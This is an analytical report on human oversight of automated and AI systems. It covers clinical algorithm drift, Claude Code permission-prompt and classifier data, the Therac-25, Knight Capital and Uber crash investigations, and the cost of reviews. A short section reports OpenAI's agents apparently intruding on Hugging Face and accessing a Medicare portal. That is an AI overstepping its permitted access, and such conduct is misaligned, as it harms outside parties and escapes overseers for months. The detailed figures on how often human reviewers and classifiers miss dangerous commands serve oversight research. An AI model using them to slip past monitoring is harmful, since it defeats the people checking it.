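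KFF Health News' *Health care AI, intended to save money* describes an algorithm at the University of Pennsylvania's health system that predicts which cancer patients are likely to die and prompts their doctors to discuss end-of-life preferences. A routine technical check revealed that the algorithm had become 7 percentage points worse at predicting deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to Ravi Parikh, the oncologist who led the study, the algorithm failed hundreds of times to prompt a conversation with a patient who needed one.

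The doctors had little chance of noticing the decline themselves. When the algorithm wrongly rated a patient as low-risk, they received no message, just as they received none about patients who were doing well. Only someone who compared the predictions with the deaths could see that the algorithm was getting worse.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends tracking subgroups separately, because an overall figure can hide a decline in one of them, as in the example of the new scanner. It also advises hospitals to record how often staff override the system and to be able to restore an earlier version.

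Override rates are among the easiest of these figures to collect, but few researchers publish them. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* reviewed 50 studies, only 4 of which documented how often clinicians overrode the AI's alerts. The rates ranged from 12 to 38 per cent. These rates do not measure how well clinicians identified the AI's errors. If 12 per cent of a system's alerts are wrong, clinicians who override 12 per cent could have rejected all the wrong alerts or only correct ones. Override rates also exclude patients for whom the system should have raised an alert but didn't.

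A model can be widely used without anyone having done this work. El Arab and colleagues cite an independent evaluation of a sepsis prediction model that many hospitals had adopted. The model was poor at distinguishing patients with sepsis from others, and could have burdened staff with many alerts. Cost partly explains why this work is not always done. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, asked in the KFF Health News article whether AI would be viable if it raised the cost of care by 20 per cent. Robert Califf, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, said he did not believe any American health system could validate an AI algorithm in its own clinical care.

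### Experienced users of coding agents

Companies that make software agents have many records because their products can log every approval and interruption. In February 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an analysis of millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, its coding agent that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. By default at the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action, but users could set it to approve all actions automatically for a whole session.

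The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports how people's behaviour differed with experience.

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent's actions all went ahead automatically | about 20% | over 40% (after about 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | about 5% | about 9% |

A turn is the work an agent does before returning control to the user. Anthropic interprets the figures as a change of strategy. New users approve each action in advance, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In the terms used earlier, users move from being in the loop to being on it. If Anthropic is right, experienced users check fewer actions but choose better moments to intervene.

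The same figures could also mean that experienced users check less. They interrupt 9 per cent of turns, and the figures don't show whether anyone was watching during the other 91 per cent. Part of the rise in interruptions could also come from a change of setting, without any improvement in attention. A user who approves every action can refuse a bad one when the agent asks, but once those requests are turned off, the user can stop it only by interrupting.

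The most common reason for interrupting, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or correct the agent. Another 17 per cent of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which matches the interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, in which long running times made developers suspicious. In other cases, people had all the help they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves. If these proportions also hold for experienced users, those users interrupt about 3 turns in 100 to correct the agent or give it context. That would be impressive if 4 turns in 100 went wrong but poor if 20 did, and interruption records alone can't show which is closer to the truth.

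The figures also don't prove that experience makes users more trusting. Users who distrusted the agent probably gave up long before their 750th session, so the experienced group may have been more trusting from the start. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reprints Anthropic's text, adds that some of the rise may come from users who always wanted the agent to have more independence but took time to change the default settings, which required approval for every action.

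Anthropic also found less human involvement in harder work. Among actions that agents took through its public programming interface, 87 per cent had some form of human oversight when the task was simple, such as editing a line of code, and 67 per cent when it was complex, such as writing a compiler. In the interviews, developers checked more closely when an error would matter more. Both findings may hold, because a complex task is not necessarily dangerous and may involve too many actions for anyone to approve them all.

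The agent does some of the checking itself. On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most demanding tasks as on the simplest. These questions can alert a person to a doubtful decision, but they don't protect against mistakes the agent makes without showing doubt.

### Permission prompts and a dangerous command

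Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of the agent's permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the plans it presented before starting work.

Anthropic suggests that many users approve prompts by reflex, but the 97 per cent figure doesn't establish this. Nearly all the commands were probably safe, so an ideal overseer would also have approved nearly all of them. The comparison with plans is more informative, because it shows that users are willing to say no. But judging a plan is different from judging a command, since a user may reject a plan that contains no mistake because she prefers another approach or has changed her mind.

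About 62 per cent of users had also at some point bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic paid for an experiment to see how 1,053 professional testers would respond to a permission prompt they should refuse. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

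Only 143 of them, or 13.6 per cent, refused the dangerous command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This resembles the vigilance decrement in Mackworth's experiments, although the post doesn't say how many testers had seen 50 prompts or whether the dangerous one came at a random moment. If its timing depended on how a session went, the late group might have included a larger share of people who clicked through prompts quickly.

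For a rough idea of whether the testers failed to recognise danger or were reluctant to refuse, suppose they rejected safe commands as often as Claude Code's ordinary users reject permission prompts, which is 3 per cent of the time. Then:

d′ = z(0.136) − z(0.03) = −1.10 + 1.88 ≈ 0.8

c = −½ (−1.10 − 1.88) ≈ 1.5

On these figures, the testers were both bad at telling dangerous commands from safe ones and very reluctant to object. The calculation is only a rough guide, because the 3 per cent comes from a different group, people working on their own projects, and some of the commands they rejected may have been harmful. Small changes in the assumption also change the result a lot.

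| Assumed share of safe commands that testers rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3% | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Approving prompts without reading them would also lower the measured d′, as in the earlier example of inattention. The decline over a session is also ambiguous. If the share of safe commands that testers rejected fell from 3 to 0.5 per cent, a higher criterion could explain the whole fall from 17 to 5 per cent, even if testers could still recognise danger as well as before.

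Taken at face value, a d′ of 0.8 and a c of 1.5 also imply how much the testers cared about mistakes. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, their criterion would be optimal only if approving a dangerous command were about 300 times as bad as refusing a safe one. If an unnecessary refusal wastes ten seconds, approving a dangerous command would be as bad as losing a little less than an hour of work. The owner of a company database would probably consider it much worse, but the testers didn't own anything that the command could damage.

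This is the main reason to doubt that developers would do equally badly in their own code. A developer who knows what is in a folder may notice at once that a command would delete it, much as the paediatric doctors noticed invented statements about children they had just examined. She also has to deal with the consequences of a mistake. But the test was easier than ordinary work in some respects, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous and people who know they are being evaluated may take extra care.

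Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the experiment to defend a change to its own product, which would no longer ask users to approve each action by default. In the new *auto mode*, an automated classifier reviews the actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. It blocked 89 per cent of the same dangerous commands. The post does not report how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked in the test, so readers can't calculate its d′ or tell how much of its advantage comes from a greater tendency to block commands of any kind.

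In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions and that auto mode is better than asking them constantly. But he objects that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands would still have gone ahead, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims. The number of dangerous commands that get through also depends on how much work people hand over. The classifier missed about an eighth as many dangerous commands as the testers did, so if users let the agent run eight times as many commands, and the same share are dangerous, about as many dangerous ones will get through as before.

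Anthropic supports its case with records from real sessions in May and June 2026. Among sessions its safety system flagged for review, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. These records avoid the artificial setting of the experiment, but users chose their own mode, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different work. A model, not a person, graded the harm. Because the comparison covers only flagged sessions, it doesn't show how often harm occurs across all sessions in either mode.

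Anthropic's totals show that combining both, by having people check the commands that the classifier allowed, would have added little in the experiment.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5 per cent. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently also harder for people to recognise, so a human check placed after it would catch fewer of them than the overall catch rate suggests.

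In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The user then faces the kind of takeover Bainbridge described, but unlike the testers, she at least has a warning that the agent has been attempting actions the classifier rates as risky.

Anthropic recommends that people continue to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. The experiment gives little reason to expect this review to work well if it is one more permission prompt in a long series. Users readily reject plans, which suggests that they might do better with a few substantial decisions, but Anthropic did not test how many people would catch dangerous steps planted in plans.

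## Accident investigations and the warnings that preceded failure

Records from everyday use show what people approved and rejected, but seldom what harm followed. Accident investigators start from the harm and work back through messages, recordings and testimony to find out who could have foreseen it, and they usually find that somebody could have. The important details for oversight are what the early sign was, who could see it, when, and why it did not lead to action.

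### Six overdoses at four hospitals

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. AECL, a Canadian state-owned company, installed eleven in Canada and the United States. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits, letters and government files.

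The first sign came from a patient in Marietta, Georgia, who felt intense heat during treatment and told the technician, "You burned me." The technician replied that this was impossible. About two weeks later, the hospital's physicist noticed a red mark on her back that matched the one on her front, as if a burn had gone through her body. He later estimated that she had received one or two doses 75 to 100 times the usual size. The head of the department said the staff were confused because they had never seen an overdose that large and did not know what one looked like.

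Each hospital then went through much the same thing.

| Overdose | What the staff saw | What AECL told hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta | A burn that seemed to pass through the body | The suspected beam fault was not possible |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | Repeated pauses showing "no dose", then burning and swelling | Check a part's position before treating (a letter to US users that mentioned no injury) |
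| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Red stripes on the patient's hip | The machine could not have caused this, and there were apparently no similar cases |
| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | "Malfunction 54" on the screen and a patient pounding on the door | An overdose was not possible, and AECL knew of no others |
| April 1986, Tyler | The same message and a second burned patient | AECL at first could not reproduce the fault |

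A single hospital had good reason to think its case was a fluke. If unexplained burns of this kind occur once in every 20 years of a machine's use for reasons unrelated to the machine, one hospital has about a 3 per cent chance of seeing one in seven months, which is unusual but plausible. The chance of three or more among eleven machines in the same period is about 1 in 230. Anyone who knew of the first three cases should have suspected the machine by the end of 1985.

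AECL was best placed to do this, but how much it knew is disputed. Its quality assurance manager wrote that nobody had reported the Marietta injury to the company until March 1986, although the patient had filed her lawsuit in November 1985. Regulators were worse placed because, as Leveson and Turner explain, US rules required manufacturers and importers, but not hospitals, to report injuries until Congress changed the law in 1990. A government study found that the Food and Drug Administration knew of less than 1 per cent of the deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals.

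Reassurance from AECL also made staff less willing to suspect the machine. After the Hamilton accident, the company modified its machines and claimed they were now at least 100,000 times safer, although it did not know for certain what had gone wrong. Yakima's physicist later wrote that staff had not believed the machine could have malfunctioned because of this improvement. The physicians in the heart-sound experiment were similarly told that their AI was 96 per cent accurate, and most failed to notice its decline.

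Some people did recognise a danger but could not get AECL to act, so better pooling would not have solved everything. In November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator asked the company to make the machine stop completely after certain malfunctions, so that operators could no longer continue by pressing a single key. AECL only cut the number of times they could do so from five to three. In Tyler the following March, the operator pressed that key after the first overdose, and the machine fired again as the patient was trying to get up. The display had shown a large underdose, and she could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken.

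Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, found the explanation after the second accident there. He and the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed, repeated the procedure until they could produce Malfunction 54 at will. It appeared when someone edited the prescription quickly, as an experienced operator would.

Ever since the University of Chicago got its Therac-20, an earlier model, the machine's fuses had blown as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students used it, then stopped blowing for months. The university's physicist, Frank Borger, traced the blown fuses to the same software error only after hearing about the fault at Tyler. The error had never hurt anyone in Chicago because the Therac-20 had separate protective circuits that kept the beam off.

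### Ninety-seven e-mails before the market opened

On 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in the software that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, found that a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new system switched it on by accident. Power Peg kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests, and in 45 minutes it turned 212 small orders into more than 4 million trades.

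The early sign was a series of automatic e-mails that an internal system began sending at about 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened. They named the order software and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight's staff received 97 of them before trading started. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they came in. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the opening either.

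The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses if it had included these messages in its monitoring. That is plausible, but reading the e-mails would not have been enough. Knight had retired Power Peg nine years earlier, so a message that it was disabled could have looked reassuring unless the reader wondered why the software still referred to it.

A second sign appeared when trading began. Senior staff saw large positions building in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not display that limit, raised no automatic alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the large ones came from. By the end Knight held about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions. If these grew at a steady rate, they passed the $2 million limit in less than a second. No overseer could have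 stopped the orders that quickly, but an automatic cut-off could have, and Knight had not connected one to the account.

When Knight's staff intervened, they made things worse. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old function on those servers too. They knew something was badly wrong and had the authority to act, but they lacked a correct explanation and were looking for one while the system was still trading. The SEC found that Knight had no procedure telling its technology staff when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

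Knight also had a smaller warning ten months earlier, when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. The company fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send wrong orders.

### A test vehicle and its driver

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test vehicle killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the vehicle's data and cameras. The table is based on its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

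| Seconds before impact | Software | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | – | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Classifies her as an unknown object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
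| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in its path and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about now |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | – | Turns the steering wheel |

The repeated reclassification was an early sign, but no person could see it. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it could not determine that the pedestrian was crossing the road. The driver's screen showed the route and the vehicle's movement. When the software detected an emergency, it held back the brakes for one second without alerting the driver. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the vehicle brake violently, and it relied on the driver to deal with real emergencies.

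The driver streamed a television programme on her phone throughout the trip and looked down for 34 per cent of the time the vehicle was moving on public roads. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to avoid the crash. Some attentive drivers might still have failed to do so, since more than a quarter of the drivers in the test-track experiments hit an object they were looking at.

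Uber's managers also had months to notice that their drivers used their phones at work. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the others. Every vehicle had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, usually only after someone had reported a driver. Nobody had reported the driver in Tempe, who had a clean disciplinary record and had won an award for her performance. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked her videos before the crash.

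Random checks would have taken little effort. If drivers used their phones on one trip in ten, a supervisor who watched 30 trips chosen at random would have had a 96 per cent chance of seeing phone use at least once. The checks would also have shown how common the habit was, which can't be judged from the 18 known cases because most of them came from complaints.

About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting two employees in each vehicle. One had watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber told the NTSB that a new tablet had simplified the recording and that using one person allowed it to run more vehicles. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including General Motors' Cruise, used two people. In Skitka's experiment, a second crew member did not reduce errors, so a second employee might not have spotted the pedestrian. But a colleague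 in the next seat would have made it harder for the operator to watch television for 39 minutes.

After the crash, Uber went back to having two people in each car. It also installed cameras that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber stopped suppressing the brakes as well, and told investigators that this had caused no increase in false alarms. But its cars now had a top speed of 25 miles per hour, down from 45 at the time of the crash, so the result doesn't show that the original worry about false alarms was unfounded.

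### Two delays in 2026

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, suffered an intrusion from 11 to 13 July 2026 and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). In a separate incident in June, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it in September.

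The delay was therefore about a week for the Hugging Face intrusion and between one and three months for the Medicare access. Hugging Face had made the intrusion public four days before OpenAI traced it to its agents, so OpenAI already knew there was something to explain. The dates alone don't establish whether anyone could have seen a sign of either incident sooner, but OpenAI's staff had no chance to respond to the Medicare access for at least a month after it happened.

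### What carries over to AI

The Therac-25 and Knight's order software were automated but not AI. Both followed rules that programmers had written, and the faults lay in particular pieces of code. Uber's system relied partly on machine learning, and OpenAI's agents are AI systems that choose many of their own steps.

This difference limits what can be learned from Hager's success. He could prove that the Therac-25 was at fault because typing the right keystrokes quickly enough reproduced the malfunction. An AI model may misread one scan and correctly read another that looks identical to a radiologist, and an update may remove the error before anyone investigates. A hospital that can't reproduce a failure needs records of many cases to show that the failure exists, so pooling records is more important for AI than it was for the Therac-25.

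The reporting failures apply more directly to AI systems, because they involved people rather than code. A hospital can still assume that odd behavior is a problem only at its own site, and a company can still send an accurate message to people who have no duty to read it. A log of every doubtful step an AI agent takes would help as little as Knight's 97 e-mails if nobody were assigned to read it.

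Leveson and Turner note that coding errors like those in the Therac-25 are unusual in computer-related accidents. More often, the designers have left something out or mishandled a situation. This happened in the Tempe crash, where the designers of Uber's software had not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The company knew that people did this, and its driver training included motorised dummies that simulated it. Asking drivers what they met on the road would have exposed the omission, which a check that the software worked as designed would have missed.

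Independent safeguards matter in both old and new systems. The Therac-20's circuits made an otherwise lethal error harmless, but AECL left such circuits out of the Therac-25. Uber switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, that braking avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movement. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years later, Leveson warns that software now often controls even the hardware backups that remain. Such a backup gives less protection if the same fault can disable both it and the main system.

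### How investigations inflate a warning

Investigators choose their cases because something went wrong, which makes warning signs look more useful than they are. Suppose a group of firms runs automated systems for a total of 10,000 working days, and 10 of those days end in a serious failure. An odd message appears before 8 of the 10 failures. Investigators who examined only the failures would report a warning before 80 per cent of them. The value of the message depends on how often it appeared on the other 9,990 days, which they did not examine.

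| Failures preceded by the message | Uneventful days with the message | Chance of failure on a day with the message |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 10 | 44% |
| 8 of 10 | 1,998 | 0.4% |
| 8 of 10 | 7,992 | 0.1% |

The inquiry's finding is the same in every row, but the message's value as a warning differs. In the first row, anyone who ignored the message was reckless. In the second, failure is four times as likely after the message as on an average day, but staff who stopped work every time would be wrong about 250 times for each failure they prevented. In the third, the message has no predictive value, because the chance of failure after it is 0.1 per cent, the same as on any random day.

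The Therac-25's pauses show how large the missing number can be. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, reports the testimony of an operator involved in one of the overdoses, who said she had become insensitive to malfunctions. Messages were common, and most had nothing to do with patient safety. Feitelson's teaching slides about the accidents mention up to 40 pauses a day. If eleven machines had each paused only 10 times a day for 250 days a year, there would have been about 46,000 pauses over the 20 months of the accidents, or about 7,600 for each overdose.

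A sign that is nearly always false may still be worth checking when the harm is great enough, though it would be unfair to call an operator careless for pressing the key to continue after a sign that had been harmless thousands of times. At ten minutes each, 7,600 checks would take about 1,270 hours, or eight months of one person's work. A hospital might well accept that workload to prevent a fatal overdose, if the check would have revealed the danger. In Tyler, a check might not have revealed it, since the machine's calibration was normal after the first accident. A pause followed by a patient's complaint of burning was much rarer, and therefore a much better reason to stop.

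Hindsight adds a second distortion, because investigators can search all earlier events for something that looks like a warning. If a workplace has 50 kinds of unusual event, each unrelated to failure and occurring independently on 5 per cent of days, at least one will occur on about 92 per cent of days. An inquiry into any failure would therefore almost certainly find an unusual event that staff had ignored that day.

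Investigators can rule out such coincidences by showing that the fault produced the sign. The SEC did this for Knight's e-mails, which came from the same mistake with the eighth server. But a sign produced by the fault can still be hard to notice. The SEC's account doesn't include the number of automatic messages of this type that Knight's staff received on an ordinary morning. The words "Power Peg disabled" were probably rare, but people who had learned to skip all such messages would not have seen them.

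Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the Therac-25 accidents, so information about how AECL developed and tested the software is incomplete. Much of the other evidence comes from people who were suing or being sued, and who had reasons to remember giving a warning or not receiving one.

Some of the best evidence in these cases comes from moments when nothing went wrong. About 23 minutes before the crash in Tempe, the driver looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident, more than five times as long as she did just before the impact. Uber's vehicles had driven that route about 50,000 times. Reviewing a random sample of videos from those trips could have shown how often drivers looked away without consequence, and so how much of the danger came from the habit rather than from the rare occasions when the software also failed.

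## Models of how much oversight each level of autonomy needs

Uber reduced human oversight of its self-driving test cars when it halved their crews. Whether such a cut is reasonable depends on how human effort should change as a system does more on its own, and people who write about AI give at least five answers. They disagree partly because they are writing about different quantities. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper on using AI to do AI research, distinguishes the oversight a process needs from the oversight people achieve, and calls the difference the *oversight gap*. Some of the five answers are mostly about the oversight needed, and others are about what people can achieve.

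### Five answers

One view is that oversight should grow with autonomy, because a system that acts without approval has no one else to catch its errors. Lin (2025), in *Beyond Automation*, argues that agents need stricter checks once they coordinate several steps or act across programs, since one wrong inference can spread to later tasks and be hard to trace. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) formally requires an agent to face more test scenarios and reach a higher pass mark at each higher level of autonomy. The paper calls this an axiom of its framework, so it is a design choice and doesn't show how much checking is worthwhile. The requirement also covers only testing before release, so a company could meet it without assigning anyone to watch the agent at work.

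Other writers think oversight should shrink as a system proves reliable. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent earns autonomy separately for each skill. A supervisor first reviews every draft, then approves outputs before they have outside effects, and finally steps in only for exceptions. Promotion depends on how many of a run of consecutive outputs needed correction, and a person must authorise it. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) also recommends gradually reducing human intervention. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) applies the idea to medicine, but would never let a system act outside clearly defined uses or without supervision. The best argument for reducing oversight is that attention is scarce. As *Minimal Oversight* (2026) points out, a code reviewer who keeps rechecking a reliable module has less time for a fragile one.

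Correction rate is a flawed basis for promotion because, like clinicians' override rates, it depends on the supervisor as well as the system. If a supervisor stopped reading the outputs, she would make no corrections and the agent would appear perfect. *The Digital Apprentice* can also require that enough outputs pass a validated automatic quality score, but this helps only if the score detects errors that the supervisor misses.

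Other proposals base oversight on how much harm an error would do and whether it could be undone, rather than on the level of autonomy. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) allows for a person's approval when an action is high-risk or the system's confidence is low, and lighter supervision otherwise. By this standard, software that only recommends drug doses needs far more oversight than an agent that sorts holiday photographs by itself. But it is hard to know in advance which actions are dangerous. Copying new code to eight servers was a routine job at Knight Capital, but it proved dangerous when a technician missed one of them.

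Liu and Xu combine these answers. They want control to keep pace with autonomy and risk to determine the human role, but they would also relax supervision while a system performs as expected and tighten it when something abnormal happens.

One can defend the less obvious view that human effort should be highest when autonomy is low. A person has to judge every output of an advisory system, whereas Faas and colleagues note that the human role becomes more supervisory as automation increases. Bad advice can also be hard to trace once a person acts on it. If an autonomous system wrongly refuses someone a benefit, the record shows that the system did it, but when an official follows a wrong recommendation, the record shows the official's decision, and an investigator may never look at the software.

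In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policy documents, many of them about systems that advise officials, such as risk scores for judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. He found that most research suggests people can't reliably do the oversight these policies require. As a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable and let vendors and agencies shift the blame to the person who made the final decision. Green doesn't rank levels of autonomy, but his cases show why a system that only advises may need more scrutiny than its limited role suggests.

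Green's remedy belongs to the last of the five answers, limiting what a system may do where oversight can't work. He rejects both banning algorithms generally and letting them decide alone. An agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and give evidence that any human oversight it proposes is effective. It could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved that justification. At present an agency can usually satisfy a policy by naming an overseer, but Green's proposal would shift the burden of proof to the agency, which would have to show that overseers catch errors.

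Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, set the limit by type of system. Their five levels range from models that have no influence on a program's next step to models that write and run new code. They argue that people face more risk as they give up more control, and that developers should not build systems at the top level because these could override human control. They base this on a qualitative analysis of how autonomy affects values such as accuracy and safety, and did not measure harm at each level. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, also oppose full autonomy, but define it as the ability to develop one's own objectives. Lin would exclude fully independent systems wherever errors do irreversible harm, because nobody can punish a system or make it answer for its decisions.

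A coding agent that writes and runs a script already fits the short description of the top level in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. The paper's text adds that the code must go "beyond predefined constraints", so whether an agent reaches that level depends in practice on how tight its constraints are. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision independent of a system's capabilities, so developers can limit autonomy without necessarily limiting what the system is able to do.

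### What a review is worth

A simple model shows what these answers depend on. Reviewing a case pays if

p × h × L > k

where p is the error rate, h is the catch rate, L is the loss from an error that gets through, and k is the cost of the review. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for checking what software has read from financial documents, and it is equivalent to this one if reviewers introduce no errors of their own. The standard cost-loss model, which *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) uses, leaves out h, and so assumes that a review always prevents the loss.

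The next table compares an advisory system with an autonomous one. (These figures, and those calculated from them below, are illustrations and not measurements.)

| | Advisory system | Autonomous system |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate (p) | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catch rate (h) | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Loss per error (L) | 200 | 2,000 |
| Worth of one review (p × h × L) | 5 | 1.5 |
| Cost of one review (k) | 2 | 2 |
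| Does reviewing every case pay? | Yes | No |

Reviewing all of the autonomous system's decisions costs more than it saves, even though each of its errors does ten times as much harm, because the reviewer catches too few of them. Its errors are also ten times rarer, so the expected loss per case is 10 for both systems, and a reviewer of either is worth her cost if she catches more than a fifth of the errors. The autonomous system's reviewer catches less than that because errors are rare and she has less to do with each case. Her catch rate of 0.15 is pessimistic but realistic, since Anthropic's testers did slightly worse with dangerous commands. If she could keep a catch rate of 0.5, each review would again be worth 5.

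The model leaves out false alarms. Suppose the advisory system's reviewer also rejects 5 per cent of correct outputs. If each wrongful rejection costs 50, false alarms cost about 2.4 per case, which removes most of the net gain of 3. If each costs 100, the review costs more than it saves.

The cost of a review is not fixed either. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers who split their time between checking AI drafts and other work. When they are busy, every minute of checking delays other tasks, so they check only the more suspicious drafts. In the example, if a backlog raised k from 2 to 6, the advisory system's outputs would no longer be worth reviewing, even though its errors would be just as common and harmful.

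A reviewer may also weigh the costs and benefits of review differently from her employer. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that shallow review becomes rational, even for someone who means to be careful, when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote. If the advisory system's reviewer feels only a tenth of the loss, a proper review is worth 0.5 to her and costs 2. She would then have good reason to skim the case, even though her employer would want her to read it.

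### Filters and random audits

Reviewers do much better when their attention is directed to the decisions most likely to be wrong. Suppose the autonomous system makes 50 errors in 10,000 decisions, and an automatic filter flags 5 per cent of the decisions, which contain 80 per cent of the errors. Then 8 per cent of the flagged decisions are wrong. If reviewers catch half of those errors, each review is worth 0.08 × 0.5 × 2,000, or 80. Over the 10,000 decisions, the comparison looks like this.

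| | Reviews | Errors caught | Cost of reviews | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review every case | 10,000 | 7.5 | 20,000 | 15,000 |
| Review flagged cases only | 500 | 20 | 1,000 | 40,000 |

Reviewers catch nearly three times as many errors with a twentieth of the work. The gain comes partly from the higher catch rate, which is plausible because errors are more common among flagged cases. Even at the old catch rate of 0.15, each flagged review would be worth 24.

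*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) gives a more general version for checking an AI's reasoning. Under its assumptions, the best policy is to accept answers that score well on a check that takes little effort, reject those that score badly, and use a more demanding check only for those in between. How much human work this saves depends on how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's cases and 29.6 per cent of the other's, so accuracy alone is a poor basis for deciding how much oversight a system needs. A natural explanation for the gap is that the second system's errors were easier to single out.

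The filter misses ten of the 50 errors. These are among the 9,500 cases it didn't flag, which no one reviews. Unfamiliar failures are especially likely to be among those cases, because developers usually build filters from failures they already know about. Routinely reviewing the unflagged cases would barely be worthwhile even if reviewers were perfect, because only about one in a thousand is wrong and each review would be worth about 2.1.

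However, the formula counts only the error that a review stops. Reviewing a random case also provides information about the cases nobody reviewed. If the error rate in the unflagged group were 0.1 per cent, the chance of finding no errors in 3,000 random cases would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. An organisation therefore needs about 3,000 clean audits before it can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 0.1 per cent. If the auditors find one error, they need about 4,700 audits in total for the same confidence.

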